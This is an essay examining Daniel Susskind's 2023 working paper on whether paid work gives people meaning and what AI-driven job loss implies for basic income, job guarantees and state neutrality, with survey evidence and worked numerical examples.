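# Daniel Susskind's "Work and Meaning in the Age of AI"

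## The paper and the book it grew out of

Daniel Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) is a working paper on whether paid work gives people meaning, and on what follows if artificial intelligence reduces the amount or quality of that work. Susskind is an economist with research posts at King's College London and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and is Professor of Business at Gresham College. Before his doctorate he worked for the British government, first in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and then in the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street.

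Susskind presented an early draft at a Brookings conference on 4 May 2022 and at a seminar of the Oxford institute on 15 June. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published the final version in January 2023. The paper reviews research in economics, sociology, psychology and political philosophy and bases an argument on it, without a new survey or model. Its conclusions can therefore be no more reliable than the studies it draws on, and Susskind warns that many of those rely on unrepresentative samples or simple correlations. By "work" he means paid work only. He uses "meaning" more loosely, since scholars do not agree on a definition, for what some people get from work beyond the wage, such as purpose, self-fulfilment and a sense of direction.

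Susskind first reviews what philosophers, social scientists and workers themselves have said about work and meaning, and finds that the link between the two depends on the person, the period, the place and the job. He then gives economists and policymakers three reasons to care. First, meaning affects ordinary economic outcomes such as absenteeism and retirement plans. Second, AI can make jobs less meaningful even if it destroys none. Third, if jobs do disappear, the choice between a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no work required) and a job guarantee (a state promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one) depends on whether work supplies a meaning that people could not find elsewhere. Finally, he turns to political philosophy. Liberal theorists commonly hold that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another, and Susskind argues that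 AI will make this neutrality much harder to keep.

### The economics behind the argument

Most of the paper's economics comes from Susskind's earlier book, *A World Without Work* (2020), which argues that the twenty-first century will probably not provide enough well-paid work for everyone. The argument starts from two opposite effects of machines on the demand for labour. Machines substitute for people at the tasks they take over, which lowers demand, and complement people at the tasks that remain, which raises it.

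Technology complements workers in three ways, which Susskind (2020) described in a lecture on the book at the Oxford Martin School. First, it can make people better at a task, as satellite navigation helps a taxi driver on unfamiliar roads. Second, higher productivity raises incomes, and people with more money buy more goods and services. By his figures, the British economy is more than 100 times the size it was 300 years ago. Third, the economy changes, as it did from farms to factories to offices, and people who lose one kind of work can move into another.

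Fear of mass unemployment is about as old as modern economic growth. In 1812 the British Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in 1940 the *New York Times* called the debate over technological unemployment an old argument. New machines did displace workers, but most eventually found other jobs. Susskind argues that the worriers were wrong because they counted the tasks machines would take and overlooked the demand for labour machines would create elsewhere.

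An example with invented numbers shows how the balance can shift. Suppose handling an insurance claim takes ten one-hour tasks, and an office handles 100 claims a week. Machines take over two of the tasks. Claims become cheaper to handle, so the office wins enough new business to need more human hours than before. Some years later, machines do eight of the tasks, but the market for claims has stopped growing.

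| Tasks done by machines | Human hours per claim | Claims per week | Human hours per week | Claims needed to keep 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 125 |
| 8 | 2 | 150 | 300 | 500 |

If machines do two of ten equal tasks, demand has to grow by a quarter to keep everyone busy. If they do eight, it has to reach five times its original level, and if they do nine, ten times. For *m* tasks, the required multiple is 10/(10 − *m*), which rises by more with each further task. The office's surplus clerks might still find work in other firms or in new industries, as displaced workers did in the past. Extending the example to a shortage of work across the economy requires the further assumption that machines will also be better placed to do many of the new tasks.

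Susskind does add it, and he calls it task encroachment, the gradual process by which machines take on more of the tasks that people used to do. The idea reflects his disagreement with other economists about what machines can do. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had made an influential distinction between routine tasks, whose rules a worker can explain to a programmer, and non-routine tasks, which require judgement or creativity. In an interview with Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Susskind explained why he thinks this distinction failed. A doctor may be unable to say exactly how she recognises a cancerous freckle, but researchers at Stanford built a system that does it as accurately as leading dermatologists by looking for similarities among 129,450 earlier cases, without anyone having to write down the doctor's rules. Susskind therefore stopped trying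 to list the tasks that are safe from machines and assumed only that machines will do more of them over time. By 2023 he could point to newer economic models that also let the boundary between human and machine tasks move as technology improves, rather than fixing it in advance.

Task encroachment strengthens substitution, and Susskind argues that it also weakens each of the ways machines complement people. Navigation software helps a taxi driver only until software drives the car. A richer society buys more and new industries create new tasks, but machines may make those goods and do those tasks too. As evidence, he offered British agriculture, which produces about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British manufacturing, which produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 60 per cent fewer workers.

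Those figures describe two sectors whose former workers mostly moved to other sectors, so they are not evidence that a whole economy will run short of work. Susskind grants in the book that the comparison has limits. For the economy as a whole, he argues that a shortfall is possible because no economic law guarantees enough demand for the remaining tasks to keep everyone in a well-paid job. He is right, but this doesn't establish how large any shortfall would be or when it would come.

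Susskind expected the change to come slowly. He said in 2020 that for the next decade or so, technology would continue to complement workers more than it replaced them in almost all economies. The main problem in that period would be frictional technological unemployment, in which jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or turn them down because the work does not fit their sense of who they are. Some American men who lose factory jobs, for example, would rather stay unemployed than take "pink-collar" work, which is mostly done by women. Women make up 97.7 per cent of pre-school and kindergarten teachers in the United States. Susskind expects structural technological unemployment, in which there are too few jobs regardless of people's skills, location or self-image, only later.

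The men who refuse such jobs already raise the later paper's question about work and meaning. They give up income to protect an identity, which an economist who sees work only as effort in exchange for a wage will struggle to predict.

### From the book's last problem to the paper's question

Susskind calls the book optimistic. Global output per head had reached about $10,720 a year, so humanity had come close, at least in principle, to producing enough for everyone to live on. Technological unemployment would be a symptom of that success, but it would bring three new problems. The first is distribution, since most people get their share of prosperity through a wage. The second is the political power of the large technology companies. The third is meaning, because if work gives people direction as well as income, they may have less purpose in a world with less work. "Meaning and Purpose"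 is the last of twelve chapters in the Picador paperback (Susskind, 2021).

Susskind doubted whether work provides meaning before he wrote the paper. When a member of the Oxford audience suggested in January 2020 that it does, he answered that many people get no sense of identity or purpose from their jobs, and that Spartan law barred citizens from all productive work. In a preface dated 30 September 2020, he called the relationship between work and meaning "far murkier than is commonly supposed". The pandemic had strengthened that view. Some people who lost their jobs were more devastated than the lost income could explain, while others were relieved to leave jobs that were not worth the wage. These were anecdotes from an abnormal year, when lockdowns had also closed many of the places where people without work might have looked for something else to do.

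In the book, Susskind presents the doubt alongside remedies, including a basic income conditional on some contribution to the community and a public policy for leisure. In the paper, he sets these remedies aside and examines the premise. He also narrows the list of problems to two, leaving out the power of technology companies. The economic problem is how to give people an income if the labour market no longer does so reliably, and the meaning problem is how people are to find meaning if work is no longer at the centre of their lives.

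The change of audience matters as much as the narrower subject. Susskind points out that in economists' textbook model, work is a burden that people accept only for pay, yet several prominent economists tell the public that people need jobs to have a purpose. He wants them to defend the claim about purpose as carefully as they would defend a claim about wages. Political philosophers face a different difficulty, because a state that tries to supply meaning needs some view of what a meaningful life is. Susskind may have added this part of the argument late. The Oxford seminar summary for *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* covers the evidence on meaning and the choice between a basic income and guaranteed jobs, but not state neutrality.

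### Susskind's work since 2023

In 2025 Susskind considered a more extreme case, a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He argues that three limits to automation would preserve some paid work even in that world, and explains how each limit could fail.

One limit is comparative advantage. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer, he should leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, it would be efficient for machines to concentrate on the tasks where their lead is greatest and for people to do some of the rest. The argument's weakness is that it shows people would have something useful to do, but not that they could live on the wage. In some of Susskind's own models,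 the wage falls to zero.

Customers may also prefer a human being. Chess is more popular than it was before a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because spectators want to see people play, and a dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel with them. But tastes change, and few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better a machine's diagnoses became. People also think that a human ought to make some decisions for moral reasons, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Better technology won't change the minds of those who believe this regardless of results, but anyone who also gives weight to results has to concede that a good enough machine should eventually be allowed to decide.

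Preference and moral limits depend on how much customers and the public value human work. The 2023 paper is about the work's value to the worker, which can be different. A job that survives only because customers like to see a human face may mean very little to the person doing it.

In 2020, Susskind would probably not have started from AGI. In the book he mentioned a survey in which computer scientists gave even odds that machines would outdo people at "every task" within 45 years, and he found such predictions hard to believe. He told Fitch that he did not expect AGI "any time soon". But in a passage of the book reprinted as Penguin's *Preparing for a world without work*, he called it wildly implausible that machines would stop at the human level. By the spring of 2026 his doubt about timing had faded. In *A World Without Work*, a Gresham College lecture of the same title as the book, given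 on 20 April, Susskind (2026) noted that the leaders of the large technology companies expect AGI within five to ten years, and he treated the scenario as possible, though not inevitable. His basic argument never depended on AGI, because machines with narrow abilities can also encroach on one task after another, though AGI would bring the same problems sooner.

The lecture also lists four problems, where the book had three. The new one is contribution, or how people can give something to society when they can no longer do so through their work and taxes. Susskind had already raised this in the interview with Fitch, as an objection to an unconditional basic income, and in 2026 he made it one of the main problems. The paper leaves it out by dividing the subject into income and meaning. A man who lives on a basic income and paints all day may have enough money and a strong sense of purpose,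 but his neighbours may still resent that he gives nothing back.

The labour market of 2026 provides an early, partial test of the forecast that complementing would continue to outweigh substitution for a decade. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, report that unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 reached 5.3 per cent, and describe the entry-level market for graduates as one of the weakest in decades. A rate for one age group cannot show whether total employment has fallen or how much of the weakness comes from AI. It also cannot separate frictional from structural unemployment, because graduates without work count as unemployed whether there are jobs they cannot take up or too few jobs.

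Susskind's latest book, *What Should My Children Do?*, is about preparing for such a market. It came out in Britain on 10 September 2026 and in the United States on 17 November, according to a page of the same name by Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh summarises the book as advising parents to forget about "future-proof" skills, because nobody knows enough about AI to pick them, and to make sure that children master the basics. The publisher, Penguin Random House, adds fluency with AI and the trained ability to pay attention. Richard Murnane, one of the three economists whose distinction between routine and non-routine tasks Susskind had rejected, reviewed the book in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI* (2026). He stresses that students need help to tell when AI is acting as a companion, a collaborator or a competitor.

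The new book's subtitle, *How to Flourish in the Age of AI*, returns to a question Susskind left open in 2020. He told Fitch then that people tend to conflate working with flourishing, that the skills people need for work might stop helping them flourish, and that he was not sure anyone had a good answer about which skills people would need in a world with less work. In an endorsement, William Hague, the chancellor of Oxford University, praises the new book's argument that schools should cultivate character as well as teach competence. That would be the beginning of an answer, and it would apply to people with or without jobs.

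## Does paid work give people meaning?

Economists make four different claims about what work does for people, and these are easily confused. In the textbook model of labour supply, work is purely a burden, which Adam Smith called "toil and trouble", and people accept it for the wage. David Autor has said publicly that work gives people's lives structure and meaning, which leaves room for other sources. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, goes further. He has written that good jobs, and not redistribution, give people purpose, and Susskind takes him to assume that work is necessary for a meaningful life. Robert Shiller of Yale wants economists to care more about what he calls the "meaning of life number" than about GDP or productivity. His claim is about what economics should aim for, and someone could accept it while believing that most meaning comes from family or religion.

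Susskind accepts that the textbook model is simple, since every model leaves something out. Leaving out meaning did little harm while economists mainly studied wages and employment, but it matters more now that they appeal to meaning when they argue about policy.

The theory is not hard to repair. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, write a worker's utility as

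U = Y(w, e) + M(θ, x, e) − C(e)

Here Y is the benefit of the income that a worker earns at wage *w* with effort *e*, and C is the cost of that effort, including the leisure the worker gives up. The new term, M, is meaning, which depends on four features of the job that make up x: its mission and the autonomy, sense of competence and connection to other people it offers. The weights θ represent how much a particular worker cares about each feature. If M is zero, the model reduces to the textbook one.

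Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour's pay is worth 6 to a worker, an hour's meaning is worth 2, and the burden of working *e* hours is *e*²/2. She does best by working until the burden of one more hour equals its value in pay and meaning, which happens at 6 + 2 = 8 hours. In a meaningless job at the same wage, she would stop at six hours. She would do two hours of the meaningful job without pay, which the textbook model cannot explain. In an alienating job, where M is negative, she would work fewer than six hours at the same wage.

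The equation covers the first two claims well, but it cannot settle Acemoglu's. C includes any meaning the worker would have found in her free time as part of the leisure she gives up, without showing it separately. To know whether work is necessary, we need to know what people would do with those hours instead.

### What philosophers thought of work

Susskind also looks to the history of ideas. Plato gave artisans no part in governing his ideal state. Aristotle wrote that citizens should not live as artisans or tradesmen, because such a life is "ignoble and inimical to excellence". (Susskind also credits Plato with saying that the best state would not make an artisan a citizen and that Thebes kept recent tradesmen out of office, but both remarks come from the third book of Aristotle's *Politics*.) Marx, writing about factories and mills, thought that a worker is at home only when he is not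 working. But he also thought that people realise their nature through work if they control it rather than have it imposed on them.

This history shows that attitudes to work change. Educated Greeks could believe that manual work disqualified people from public life, so the modern habit of putting a job at the centre of a good life is not the only possible one. The history does not show which attitude is right, and it is little evidence of how workers felt, since Aristotle did not record what potters thought of their work. Marx is more useful here because he makes a testable prediction that people with more control over their work should find more meaning in it.

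### Two ways to call a job meaningful

Testing whether paid work gives people meaning requires a definition of meaningful work, and one of Susskind's doubts about the whole literature is that scholars have not agreed on one. Some call work meaningful if it serves a social purpose, others if it engages the worker's abilities or if the worker finds it fulfilling. They also disagree about whether to accept the worker's own judgment or use a standard that does not depend on it.

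*What Makes Work Meaningful?*, by Zhou, Davies and colleagues, describes a job that is meaningful by some definitions but not others. A developer who builds deepfake technology to spread misinformation may use much skill and creativity, work with little supervision and go home satisfied. His work is meaningful by the standard of self-realisation but not by that of social contribution, because it does harm. Asking the developer will not resolve this, since he may sincerely believe that his videos serve a good cause.

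Milder disagreements of this kind are fairly common. When YouGov (2024) polled 5,889 British workers, 14 per cent found their job fulfilling but did not think it made a meaningful contribution to the world, and 7 per cent thought the reverse. So for about a fifth of workers, whether their job is meaningful depends on whether "meaningful" refers to fulfilment or contribution.

### Pointless jobs

The best-known evidence that work lacks meaning comes from an earlier version of that poll. In 2015, YouGov found that 37 per cent of British workers thought their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, while 50 per cent thought it did and 13 per cent were unsure. Susskind cites the figure as "almost 40 per cent". The anthropologist David Graeber built on it in his 2018 book *Bullshit Jobs*. He defined a bullshit job as one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify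 its existence, and he argued that more than half of all work fits this definition. He reached that total by counting many of the remaining jobs as support for the pointless ones, although the people in those jobs had not called them pointless when asked.

Researchers have since tested the claim with larger surveys, and their results depend heavily on what they asked.

| Survey | What workers judged | Negative answers |
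|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2024 | The same | 33% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2020 | Whether the job is meaningful | 26% |
| YouGov, United States, after the 2024 election | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 20% |
| Walo, United States, 2015 data | How often they feel a positive impact on community and society | 19% |
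| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries, published 2018 | Whether the job is useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, EU, 2005–2015 data | How often they feel they do useful work | about 5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, UK, 2023–24 | The same | 5% |

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, point out that contributing to "the world" is a demanding standard. A hairdresser may doubt that she meets it and still know that she is useful to her customers. The answer options matter too. Zhou and colleagues offered five, from "never" to "always". Three-quarters of people felt they did useful work always or most of the time, and 5 per cent rarely or never, so about a fifth must have said "sometimes". A poll that offers only yes, no and don't know forces such people to choose. The gap between 33 and 5 per cent, in the same country at almost the same time, is probably due more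 to this than to any disagreement about the facts.

Graeber was wrong about the scale of the problem. Soffia and colleagues found that the share of European workers who see their jobs as useless was small and falling, and that it had little to do with the occupations or the indebted young graduates he had pointed to. More recent data are consistent with this. Eurofound, an EU agency, reported in April 2026 that more than 80 per cent of workers find their work useful, based on more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*.

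Graeber may have been partly right about where the useless jobs are. The sociologist Simon Walo counted Americans as seeing their work as socially useless if they said it "never" or "rarely" felt useful, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. After he accounted for poor working conditions, people in most of the occupations Graeber had named, including sales, finance and management, were still more likely to see their work as socially useless. Love reports in *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* that lawyers were the exception.

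Soffia and colleagues prefer Marx's explanation, that people come to see their jobs as useless when bad management or a lack of control stops them from using their abilities. The British figures fit this fairly well. Among workers with strong support from their managers, 44 per cent always feel they do useful work, against 19 per cent of those with little support. Discretion over one's own tasks is the closest measure to what Marx had in mind, and here the figures are 44 per cent for workers with high discretion and 25 per cent for those with low discretion. Pay hardly matters, and the lowest-paid third are slightly more likely than the highest-paid third to feel useful all the time. These are correlations, though, and people who already believe in their jobs may judge their managers more kindly.

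Susskind's two American figures are weaker evidence that work lacks meaning. The first is that almost 70 per cent of workers are not engaged in their work or are actively disengaged from it. That share has hardly changed. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts engagement at 31 per cent in the first half of the year. But Gallup defines engagement as involvement in and enthusiasm for work and the workplace, which it calls a much higher bar than satisfaction. A nurse who is sure that her work matters could easily not count as engaged because her hospital has worn her out. The second figure, that only half of American workers get a sense of identity from their job, is more relevant, but people can find a job worthwhile without getting a sense of identity from it.

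### What people leave out

Susskind gives most prominence to a survey that did not prompt people to mention work. For *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, a Pew Research Center report, Silver, van Kessel and colleagues (2021) asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies which aspects of their lives they found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying". People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into topics. In the median country, 25 per cent mentioned their occupation or career, and the share ranged from 43 per cent in Italy to 6 per cent in South Korea. Work was among the top three topics in 12 of the 17.

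Susskind writes that, on a generous reading, many people find meaning in their work and, on a less generous one, most people do not immediately think of it. The second reading is accurate as he words it, but it does not show that work lacks meaning for the people who didn't mention it. Family was the most common topic, yet only 38 per cent of people mentioned it in the median country, and this does not mean that the other 62 per cent find their families meaningless.

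The answers were also short. A median of 34 per cent of respondents named only one topic, and in South Korea 62 per cent did, which helps to explain why so few Koreans mentioned work. In the United States, 23 per cent gave no real answer because the question puzzled them or they preferred not to reply. Pew interviewed adults in general, including pensioners and others who had no job to mention.

People answer very differently when asked directly about their work. In Britain, 20 per cent of Pew's respondents mentioned their work unprompted. But when YouGov asked British workers in 2020 whether their job was meaningful, in a poll prompted by Susskind's own book, only 26 per cent said that it lacked meaning. Unprompted answers show what comes to mind first, but they are a poor measure of what people would miss if they lost it.

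Pew's data show more clearly how much people differ. In Britain, 28 per cent of those with above-median incomes mentioned work, against 11 per cent of the rest. This may not conflict with the finding that pay has little to do with feeling useful, since the poorer half of all adults probably includes more people without jobs. Workers also differ in what they want. In the YouGov poll, 87 per cent said having a meaningful job was important to them, while 11 per cent considered it less important.

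### Paying people to do pointless things

Susskind also has doubts about cause and effect. Surveys like Eurofound's and Pew's have good samples, but they cannot show that a feature of a job causes the meaning people report. Experiments can show this, and Cassar and Meier collect many of them.

In one experiment, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid people to assemble Lego figures. They kept some participants' finished figures and destroyed other participants' figures as soon as they were built. The work was otherwise the same, but people whose figures were destroyed wanted 40 per cent more money to do it. Vanessa Burbano told some workers in two online marketplaces about their employer's socially responsible activities, and the lowest wage they would accept fell by 12 per cent in one marketplace and 44 per cent in the other. A political purpose can also motivate people. Those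 who stuffed envelopes for a political campaign were 72 per cent more productive when they worked for their favourite party than when they worked for its opponent.

The evidence on job design also supports this conclusion, though more of it comes from surveys. Workers with more autonomy are more satisfied, and symbolic awards, which cost almost nothing, raised performance on a data-entry task by 12 per cent. Here too, not everyone cares about these features of a job. The median doctoral student in science and engineering would give up 18 per cent of salary for a job that allowed them to publish, but just over a fifth of students put no value on publishing.

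These results refute the textbook model as a description of why people work, because workers accept less money for the same effort when it has a point. But they don't show that work makes a life meaningful. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) deliberately used a basic definition, on which work has meaning if someone recognises it or it has some purpose. Someone may dislike seeing his Lego figure destroyed and still get very little out of building it.

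### Losing a job

If work gives people something besides money, losing it should hurt them more than the lost income explains. Many researchers have found that unemployment is associated with a sharp fall in life satisfaction, and that a substantial part of the fall remains after they control for income.

The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel watched what people did with their time and found growing apathy and ill will. The villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men without work walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street. The drop in library borrowing is especially telling, because people had far more time to read and poverty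 alone does not obviously explain it.

It is less clear that what they had lost was meaning. A job also provides a timetable, company and standing among the neighbours, and losing one brings shame and worry about the future. Controlling for income removes none of these effects. If meaning is defined broadly enough to include them all, a club or a volunteer fire brigade might supply much of it. The Marienthal evidence is also limited because it comes from a single village, where job losses coincided with poverty and a national depression.

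Studies of unemployment also leave out people who have happily stopped working, because the unemployed are people who want a job and do not have one. One British man in Pew's survey gave as his entire answer to the question about meaning, "The fact that I no longer work." He may be unusual, since no more than 4 per cent of people in any of the 17 places surveyed mentioned retirement.

Susskind's broadest doubt is that researchers have measured all these effects in societies organised around work, where people spend their youth preparing for a job and their old age retired from one. In a world where most adults had no job, people might find meaning in whatever they did instead. The lack of evidence from such a world is a good reason not to project today's findings about unemployment onto it, and an equally good reason not to be confident that people would adapt.

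### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Susskind concludes that where work does give people meaning, this is evidence only that work is a sufficient condition for meaning, and "certainly not a necessary one". Taken strictly, the claim that work is sufficient is wrong. If it were true, everyone with a job would find meaning, but even on the lowest estimate one British worker in twenty rarely or never feels useful. The evidence supports the weaker claim that paid work can give some people meaning in some jobs. Susskind comes close to saying this when he writes that "some but not all work is meaningful".

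Susskind is right that paid work is not strictly necessary for a meaningful life, since one contented pensioner or full-time mother is a sufficient counterexample. But Acemoglu's argument still holds if most people would find no adequate replacement for a good job, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Pew's survey, slightly more British people mentioned hobbies (22 per cent) than work (20 per cent) as a source of meaning. However, Cassar and Meier cite a study of American and British data by Andrew Bryce, who found that people rate time spent working as more meaningful than time spent socialising or relaxing. Neither result shows what the same people would do if their jobs disappeared.

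The evidence from Marienthal comes nearer to showing that paid work gives people meaning. It also counts against the hope that joblessness would be easier to bear if it were widely shared, because nearly everyone in the village was out of work and they still withdrew from one another. But they were poor, and they had not chosen or prepared for a life without work. The Spartan citizens whom Susskind mentioned to his Oxford audience had a secure living and a long tradition of doing without productive work, but they had helots to farm for them and an army that took up most of their time.

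## What follows for policy: better jobs, basic income or guaranteed jobs

Susskind thinks economists should care about the link between work and meaning, even though it varies so much from person to person, partly because meaning appears to affect outcomes they already study. In *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, Nikolova and Cnossen (2020) used interviews with 48,420 employees in 30 European countries from 2005, 2010 and 2015. They scored each job from 0 to 100, based on whether people felt they did useful work and did it well. They then compared workers who were similar in pay, occupation, age and many other respects.

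Workers with higher scores took fewer sick days, were more likely to have had training in the past year and wanted to retire later, but the differences are small. In Nikolova and Cnossen's estimates, each extra point goes with a fall of 0.004 in the logarithm of sick days and a rise of 0.025 years in the desired retirement age. Ten points therefore go with about 4 per cent fewer sick days, or a third of a day from an average of eight, and a wish to retire three months later. The April 2020 version of their paper mistakenly gives these differences as almost one sick day a year and two and a half years. Ten points also go with a one percentage point higher chance of training. The median worker already scores about 90, so half the workforce has little room to gain even ten points.

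These are correlations too, and good health may explain both why a worker likes her job and why she rarely calls in sick. The experiments in which people accepted lower pay for work with a purpose are better evidence for Susskind's point.

### The jobs that remain

Public debate about automation focuses mostly on the number of jobs. Its best-known figure is probably Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs are at risk. Susskind objects that technology also changes the jobs that survive. Economists usually call a job good if it pays well, and Acemoglu adds security. Susskind wants the definition to include meaning as well.

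Susskind gives three reasons to doubt the common expectation that machines will improve work by taking over its dull parts. First, machines now also do tasks that people find interesting, such as diagnosing illness and designing buildings. Second, many of the tasks that machines cannot do belong to insecure, low-paid service jobs and are no more meaningful than the tasks they can do. Third, technology can make the remaining work worse by letting employers watch their staff more closely, set more exact targets and change shifts at short notice.

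The first reply is now hard to dispute. In Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a webinar with Acemoglu and others, Susskind said he had used ChatGPT to suggest titles for a book and to write bedtime stories for his six-year-old. He found it most useful for tasks that would normally have required his creativity.

The evidence on the second is mixed. After allowing for differences in working conditions, Nikolova and Cnossen found that machine operators see more meaning in their work than managers do, and that craft workers see the most. So we can't assume that office work is meaningful and factory work is not. But service and sales workers also scored higher than managers, which suggests that service jobs are less bleak than Susskind implies. And in Dur and van Lent's survey of 47 countries, people with routine tasks were among the most likely to see their job as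 useless, so automating those tasks could remove some of the work that people find pointless.

The European data give a rough idea of how much working conditions affect the meaning people find in their work. Ten points less autonomy on a 100-point scale is associated with 1.3 points less meaning, and ten points less support from colleagues and managers with 1.7 points less. Pay makes no measurable difference. If monitoring software reduced a warehouse worker's autonomy by 30 points, these estimates would predict a loss of about four points of meaning. The data are from 2015 or earlier, so they cannot show whether AI is reducing anyone's autonomy.

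Acemoglu told the Brookings audience that governments should use subsidies, prizes and regulation to steer AI towards making workers more capable. For example, developers could build tools that show teachers which part of a lesson a pupil has not understood, but far more money goes into automated teaching. Susskind was sympathetic but doubted that governments could do it. A system built to help doctors diagnose skin cancer may work so well that the doctor gets in the way, and governments that have struggled for decades to redirect energy technology may do no better with AI. Acemoglu answered that even a limited and wasteful shift towards renewable energy had made a large difference to the climate.

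Acemoglu is right that a policy does not have to work perfectly to be worth having. But steering AI towards meaningful work is harder than steering it towards employment, because a tool can keep a teacher in her job and make her more productive while giving her less say over how she teaches.

### Two problems and two schemes

Better jobs are of no use to people who cannot get one. For a future with too little work, Susskind uses his distinction between the economic problem and the meaning problem to analyse the choice between a universal basic income and a job guarantee. His argument has five steps:

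1. Without enough work, people need another source of income, and some of them also need another source of meaning.
2. A basic income and a job guarantee both provide income, and the economic differences between them are "technical rather than substantive".
3. The choice therefore depends mainly on the meaning problem.
4. A job guarantee is more attractive if work gives people meaning that they could not find elsewhere. A basic income is more attractive if work gives them little meaning, or if they could find it in other activities.
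5. So nobody can make a complete case for either scheme without taking a view on what work does for people and what could replace it.

Suppose Anna, who is 50, lost her job processing invoices to software and cannot find another. The state could pay her a basic income, or it could pay her the same amount to keep records in a public library for 30 hours a week.

| What is true of Anna | Basic income | Guaranteed job |
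|---|---|---|
| Work gave her meaning that she cannot find elsewhere | She has money but has lost her purpose | She has money and may regain her purpose |
| Work gave her meaning, but a choir and her grandchildren could too | She has money and time for both | She has money but 30 fewer hours for them |
| Work never gave her meaning | She has money and misses nothing | She has money but spends 30 hours a week on something she does not value |

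Even if work in general is an irreplaceable source of meaning, the particular job that the state finds for Anna may not restore her purpose. The argument for guaranteed jobs needs the further premise that these jobs would also provide meaning, which Susskind does not discuss.

The table also describes one person, while a country has people like each of the three Annas. If the link between work and meaning varies as much as Susskind says, any single scheme will suit some people badly. His evidence therefore supports combining the two schemes more than choosing either one alone. The state could pay everyone a basic income and offer a job to anyone who wants one, if it could afford both.

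Susskind endorses neither scheme, and says he is not taking a position on the merits of a basic income. He wants to show that people who argue about these schemes often rely on beliefs about meaning without saying so. His example is Acemoglu, who has called shared prosperity based mainly on redistribution "a fantasy". Acemoglu has doubts about whether it is feasible, but Susskind thinks Acemoglu's argument rests mainly on the claim that people could not get a similar sense of purpose from redistribution, however generous.

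This is a good example of hidden assumptions, but it fits the choice between basic income and guaranteed jobs less well. Acemoglu wants the market to provide good jobs with the help of better-directed technology, and he did not mention a job guarantee at the 2024 webinar. Part of his case would also survive if people could find purpose without work, because he could still say that no society has become broadly prosperous by redistribution alone.

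At the same event, Susskind made the claim more strongly, saying that supporters of the two schemes disagree less about economics than about the relationship between work and meaning. He did not offer a survey of advocates to support this claim about their motives. Someone could favour a basic income because it is simple to run, or a job guarantee because public services need staff, without any view on work and meaning.

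### Are the economic differences only technical?

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which Susskind calls only a first approximation. Suppose a country has 100 adults, 20 of them without work, and the state wants each of the 20 to have 10,000 a year. A basic income of that amount costs 1,000,000, because everyone receives it. If the 80 workers pay for it equally, each pays 12,500 in tax and gets 10,000 back, so the net transfer to the jobless is 200,000. A job guarantee costs 200,000 in wages, plus 80,000 for supervision and equipment at 4,000 a job. Its net cost is lower than the basic income's only if the 20 produce work worth more than 80,000.

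The two schemes have similar net costs, but a basic income requires higher tax rates because the government must collect about three and a half times as much money before returning most of it. Those higher rates may discourage people from working. A job guarantee also sets a minimum for pay and conditions, since few people will accept a private job that is worse than the guaranteed one. A basic income sets no such minimum. It lets people refuse a bad job, but it also lets them take a badly paid one that they enjoy.

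These differences matter in an economy that still needs most people to work. They matter less as machines take over production, because output then depends less on how many people work and the guaranteed jobs compete with fewer private employers. So Susskind's approximation is more accurate for the distant future he has in mind than for the transition to it. He told Fitch in 2020 that it was not quite time for a basic income, with or without conditions, and that education would matter more for the next couple of decades.

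### Paying people to contribute

In *A World Without Work*, Susskind proposed a conditional basic income (CBI), which people would receive in return for activities that their community considers valuable. According to Mike Jakeman's review in strategy+business, *A brave new workless world* (2020), these might include artistic and cultural pursuits, political activities, education, housework and care. Susskind admitted that he found it hard to say exactly what should count.

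His main reason for the condition was solidarity, which he thinks depends partly on everyone contributing what they can. He quoted the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that it is unfair for people who can work to live off the labour of others. An unconditional payment doesn't meet this objection, but a conditional one might, because it gives people without jobs another way to contribute. Susskind told Fitch that about 15 million people in Britain regularly volunteer, half as many as do paid work. He put the economic value of their work at £50 billion a year, about the same as the energy sector's, although the market pays them nothing for it.

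The CBI might also help with the meaning problem, since recipients would do something that others appreciate. But it might do harm, because someone has to check that people meet the condition, and a volunteer who must log her hours to keep her income loses some of the freedom that made volunteering attractive. Someone also has to decide which activities deserve payment, which is awkward for a state that wants to stay neutral about how people live.

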